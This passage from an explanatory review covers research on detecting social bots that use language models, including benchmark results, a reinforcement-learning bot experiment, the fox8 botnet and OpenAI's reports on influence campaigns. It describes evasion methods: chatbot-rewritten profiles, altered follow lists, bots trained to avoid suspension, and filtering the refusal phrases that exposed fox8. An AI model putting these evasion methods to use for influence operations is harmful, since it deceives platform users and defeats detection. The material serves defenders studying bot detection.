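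Other researchers have since been more open than Feng and colleagues and have released comparable material. Orenstein and Birman (2026), in *Breaking and Defending LLM-Powered Social Media Bot Detection Systems*, built on the rewriting tests and released their code and a dataset of rewritten TwiBot-20 accounts. Indiana University's Observatory on Social Media (OSoMe) lists on its *Open Source* page a dataset of AI-powered bots that impersonate real users, the software that generates the bots, and models that detect them.

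### Should researchers publish such work?

Much of the case for publishing is that bot makers didn't need the paper. The simplest disguise amounts to asking a chatbot to make a profile sound human, which an operator could easily think of. *Account-History Features* similarly defends its own research on the signals that give bots away, arguing that earlier papers had already published those signals and that buying old accounts to evade detection was a known grey-market practice. It also says its findings help defenders more than attackers, but gives no measurement to support this.

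The 2024 study showed defenders that BotRGCN, a network-based detector, was much more vulnerable to changes in accounts' follow lists than to profiles written by chatbots. A platform using such a detector might otherwise have worried mostly about the profiles. It can respond, for example, by tracking how an account's connections change over time, which a single snapshot of the network doesn't record.

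The argument against publishing the findings is that bot makers can act on them before defenders can. A systematic comparison of disguises saves bot makers trial and error, and they can try the best ones immediately. Academic defenders lost access to new Twitter data, so they can't easily check whether anyone is doing this. Platforms have the data, but the proposed defence requires far more computing than older detectors, and Tsvetkov's team didn't release it as a finished product.

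On balance, publication seems justified. The rewriting had modest effects on most detectors and required little ingenuity, so describing it revealed little. The follow-list result is more useful to an attacker, but defenders also needed to know it most. The promise of controlled access was a weaker part of the response to misuse, because it did little to keep the disguises from anyone who had read the paper.

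## Later tests and evidence from real bot campaigns

La Gatta and colleagues used Feng and colleagues' published code to test the prompted detector with newer downloadable models: Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Mistral with 7 and 24 billion. Accuracy on TwiBot-20 ranged from 0.46 to 0.67, no clear improvement over the untuned models of 2024. La Gatta and colleagues put at most four labelled examples in the prompt, while Feng and colleagues used up to 16. More examples might have helped, but adding four improved accuracy only for the two larger models.

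### Adaptive bots on an experimental platform

La Gatta and colleagues also ran the detector on data from DartPost, a social network built for research. In a five-day experiment, 80 bots shared the network with 225 people recruited online, only 86 of whom took an active part. The bots worked in four groups of 20, each promoting one opinion, such as support for a wealth tax or confidence in genetically modified food.

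A program trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) controlled each group of bots. At each step it chose whether a bot should post, follow someone, like a post or stay inactive. It received a reward when a bot gained a human follower or shifted someone's opinion, and a penalty when the platform's detector suspended a bot, after which it could activate a spare account. These bots could therefore learn to avoid suspension, unlike the accounts in a fixed dataset like TwiBot-20, which can't react to a detector.

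The prompted language models did no better than guessing, with accuracies of 0.48 to 0.53. The participants listed suspicious accounts each day, and their pooled reports reached 0.645. La Gatta and colleagues describe this as a score over all 305 accounts, but the figures fit only the 80 bots and the 86 active participants. The human score is somewhat inflated because it gives more weight to people with better records, which the researchers calculated from the correct labels for the same accounts. Counting reports without this weighting gave at most 0.596. Thirty-eight of the 80 bots received no reports.

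Tuning helped considerably. The researchers split the platform's accounts into five parts and tested each model on every part after tuning it on the other four. Llama-3.1-70B's F1 rose from 0.484 to 0.749 and its accuracy from 0.481 to 0.684. This supports the 2024 finding that language models need tuning for this task. But the training and test accounts came from the same four campaigns, so the result applies to a platform that has already identified many of a campaign's bots.

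The language model was also probably unnecessary. The platform's own detector was a random forest using behavioural figures such as posting frequency, and the bots had trained to evade it. After retraining on the same data as Llama, the random forest had an accuracy of 0.719, higher than Llama's, and an F1 of 0.723, slightly below Llama's. The best accuracy, 0.795, came from combining several tuned detectors with the human reports.

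Those reports could also supply some of the labels that tuning requires. La Gatta and colleagues retrained Llama-3.1-70B each day on accounts that participants had reported. Retraining lowered the model's F1 on the second and third days, and the researchers suggest that the early reports were too few or too unreliable. On the fourth day, F1 was 20% higher than without retraining.

### A conflicting result

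Orenstein and Birman got far better results on TwiBot-20 without tuning. They gave Llama-3-8B the profile data and all the collected tweets of 2,000 accounts, half of them bots, and repeated the instruction after the tweets to keep the model on its task. Its accuracy was 0.908, and it caught 99.3% of the bots but wrongly flagged 17.7% of the humans.

In *Generalizable Social Bot Detection via Multi-Granularity Summarization and Domain-Invariant Learning*, Qiao, Tang and colleagues (2026) prompted two more recent models, OpenAI's small GPT-5.4-nano and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2. Both did poorly on TwiBot-20. The table compares the untuned models in the three studies.

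| Untuned model | Tested by | Accuracy on TwiBot-20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | La Gatta and colleagues | 0.510 with no examples, 0.460 with four |
| Llama-3.1-70B | La Gatta and colleagues | 0.556 with no examples, 0.568 with four |
| Mistral-7B | La Gatta and colleagues | 0.550 with no examples, 0.492 with four |
| Mistral-24B | La Gatta and colleagues | 0.636 with no examples, 0.669 with four |
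| Llama-3-8B | Orenstein and Birman | 0.908, then 0.849 six months later |
| Gemma-7B | Orenstein and Birman | 0.893, then 0.795 six months later |
| Mistral-7B | Orenstein and Birman | 0.520, then 0.512 six months later |
| GPT-5.4-nano | Qiao and colleagues | 0.475 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qiao and colleagues | 0.574 |

Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B are closely related models of the same size, yet their scores differ by about 40 points. The most likely reason is that the prompts in the 2024 study contain only a profile description, whereas a full tweet history can show repeated topics, regular posting times and automated links.

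Mistral-7B was also given tweets and labelled nearly every account human, so tweets can't be the whole explanation. Qiao and colleagues found that a small tuned model did worse with raw posts than with short summaries of them, probably because long histories contain much irrelevant material. Tweets may help only models that handle very long prompts well.

Verification status may also have raised Llama's score, if the profile data included it. Under TwiBot-20's labelling rule, calling every unverified account a bot catches all the bots and mislabels only humans. Nearly all of Llama's errors were also humans labelled as bots. But the prompts in the 2024 study also include verification status, so it doesn't explain why the scores differ so much. Running one model on the same accounts with and without their tweets would be a better test.

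The drop after six months is a further reason for caution. Orenstein and Birman suggest that updates to the models caused it. They ran the models on their own computer with randomness in the output turned off, so the same model files and prompts should have given nearly the same answers. Some change in the set-up probably lowered Gemma's score by 10 points.

Rewritten content lowered Llama's accuracy by about 10% and Gemma's by about 35%, while disguised bots lowered the accuracy of the tuned ensemble from 2024 by only 2.6%.

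None of these tests included a leading model of late 2026, so how well one would do with full tweet histories is unknown.

### A botnet that gave itself away

The bots in TwiBot-20 predate ChatGPT. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, studied 1,140 Twitter accounts that apparently used ChatGPT to write posts and replies. They named the network fox8, after one of the websites it promoted.

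They found it because its operator was careless. ChatGPT often refused requests with a sentence containing "as an AI language model", and some bots posted the refusal automatically. Yang and Menczer searched for that phrase in tweets from October 2022 to April 2023 and found 9,112 accounts. They checked 100 of these by hand, and about three quarters seemed to be people sharing ChatGPT's answers. Some of the others kept linking to the same three websites, so Yang and Menczer collected every account in their search results that did so.

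The websites looked like news outlets but copied their articles from real ones and used pop-ups to urge visitors to install suspicious software. Someone had registered all three within two days in February 2023. The bots mostly promoted cryptocurrency. Of the 1,205 posts in which they accidentally revealed themselves, 81% were refusals to write harmful content, which suggests that the operator had asked for abusive comments. Such requests are more likely to trigger a refusal, so the 81% figure is weak evidence of what the bots usually posted.

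Each account looked ordinary on its own. Most were over seven years old, and they averaged 74 followers and about 150 tweets. They mixed original posts, replies and retweets, and some posted selfies stolen from other sites. Botometer detected almost none of them.

GPTZero, a commercial detector of machine-written text, also failed, giving scores near zero even to tweets in which the bot called itself a language model. OpenAI's text classifier did better. Yang and Menczer averaged its scores over each account's tweets and reached an F1 of 0.84 on a test set of the 1,140 bots and an equal number of humans.

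They then applied the same method to 1,986 random Twitter accounts, and it flagged 815. They examined the 250 highest-scoring accounts, and only a few looked suspicious. Some of the others had posted just one or two very short tweets, and "thank you" and "amen" both scored above the cut-off for a bot. This is direct evidence of the false-alarm problem in the one-in-ten example.

The bots were much easier to recognise as a group than individually. Each followed about 13 others in the network, a number that varied far less than it does among real users, and they promoted the same sites. A platform could look for such patterns without judging any single text. But the patterns differ between botnets, so a method designed to detect this botnet might miss others.

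### Detectors for bots that use language models

Yang and Menczer published the fox8 accounts and their human comparison group as a dataset, Fox8-23. In *TRACE-Bot*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested a detector designed for bots that write with language models. They used Fox8-23 and BotSim-24, a collection of such bots from a simulated environment.

TRACE-Bot processes profile text with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and numerical data with a small neural network. The numerical data include profile figures, a measure of how repetitive the order of an account's posts, replies and retweets is, and the scores that two machine-text detectors give its tweets. A final classifier combines the outputs. TRACE-Bot's accuracy was 0.985 on Fox8-23 and 0.975 on BotSim-24.

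LMBot, an earlier detector that adds network information to a language model, scored 0.897 on Fox8-23 but only 0.485 on BotSim-24, where guessing would give 0.5. BotRGCN's best version scored 0.974 on Fox8-23, but no version scored above 0.692 on BotSim-24. A good result on one collection of AI-driven bots is therefore weak evidence of how well a detector will do on another.

TRACE-Bot's scores need the same caution. Wang, Lin and colleagues trained and tested it on random parts of the same collection, so the Fox8-23 test bots came from the same botnet as the training bots. Profile data alone matched the full system on Fox8-23 (0.985) and beat it on BotSim-24 (0.990), so the signs of machine writing, the system's main novelty, added nothing on either dataset. The human accounts in Fox8-23 came from collections made years before the bots appeared, so some of the profile differences between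 humans and bots may reflect how researchers gathered the data.

Qiao and colleagues ran a harder test. They tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, on 13 older collections and tested it on two it had not been trained on, TwiBot-20 and Fox8-23. Because collections record different facts about an account, they first put every profile into one text format, with "unknown" for missing entries. They used DeepSeek-V3.2 to summarise each account's posts by theme, sentiment, emotion, style and purpose.

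They then trained the model to ignore quirks of particular collections, using a combined objective:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} + \lambda_{\text{adv}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \lambda_{\text{con}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}$$

The first term penalises wrong bot or human labels. The second uses another classifier, which learns to identify the collection an account came from. Training adjusts the main model to make this harder, so that its internal description of an account contains less information about the collection. The third term makes the descriptions of bots from different collections more alike, and does the same for humans. The $\lambda$s weight the last two terms.

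The tuned model's accuracy was 79.8% on TwiBot-20 and 96.4% on Fox8-23. Without the last two terms it was 77.1% and 93.7%, so most of the performance came from the shared format and the varied training data. The TwiBot-20 result is far better than the 52% Hays and colleagues got from a classifier trained on other collections, but slightly below the 82% they got by checking only whether an account was verified.

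The Fox8-23 result is more encouraging because the model caught bots that used ChatGPT, even though the only bots in its training data were older ones. However, three of the 13 training collections had also supplied human accounts to Fox8-23. If the team removed the duplicate accounts, the test set would have been about 80% bots, with only about 285 humans. The scores are consistent with that mix.

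### Campaigns run by people

OpenAI has a different kind of evidence because it can see what operators ask its models to do. In October 2026 it described two campaigns in *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* and said it had banned the ChatGPT accounts involved. Neither campaign relied mainly on social bots.

The Russian operation ran a fake research organisation in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that it hired local people who apparently didn't know whom they were working for, and that they wrote much of its published research themselves. The operators used ChatGPT to produce forged leaks and audio scripts, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation. At least some of the fabrications reached enough people that fact-checkers and officials publicly rebutted them. The operators also used ChatGPT to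 update their bosses, according to Huo (2026) in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*.

The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and offered articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran to online publications. OpenAI found nearly 100 such articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The operators also generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which was the part of the campaign that most resembled a botnet. The comments drew few likes, views or replies.

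OpenAI wrote that the two campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age" and that AI made some of the work easier. In June 2026, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described a different kind of case, in which accounts probably from China generated social media comments and images blaming AI data centres for higher electricity prices.

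Benchmarks such as TwiBot-20 label an account as bot or human, but they don't record who ran it, why, or whether anyone paid attention. The Russian campaign fits those labels poorly, because a detector could correctly classify its local researchers as human and still miss the operation. Even a perfect bot detector would have done little against the Iranian articles, which reached readers through real publications.

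The known cases are a biased sample, however. Yang and Menczer collected only accounts that had posted the telltale phrase, so they missed any fox8 bots that hadn't made this mistake. They expected other operators to be more careful, since a simple keyword filter would stop such posts. OpenAI can observe only operators who use its services, so it can't see the prompts of someone who runs a downloadable model privately. The bots best at passing for human are therefore the least likely to appear in either source, and we can't tell from either how common they are.
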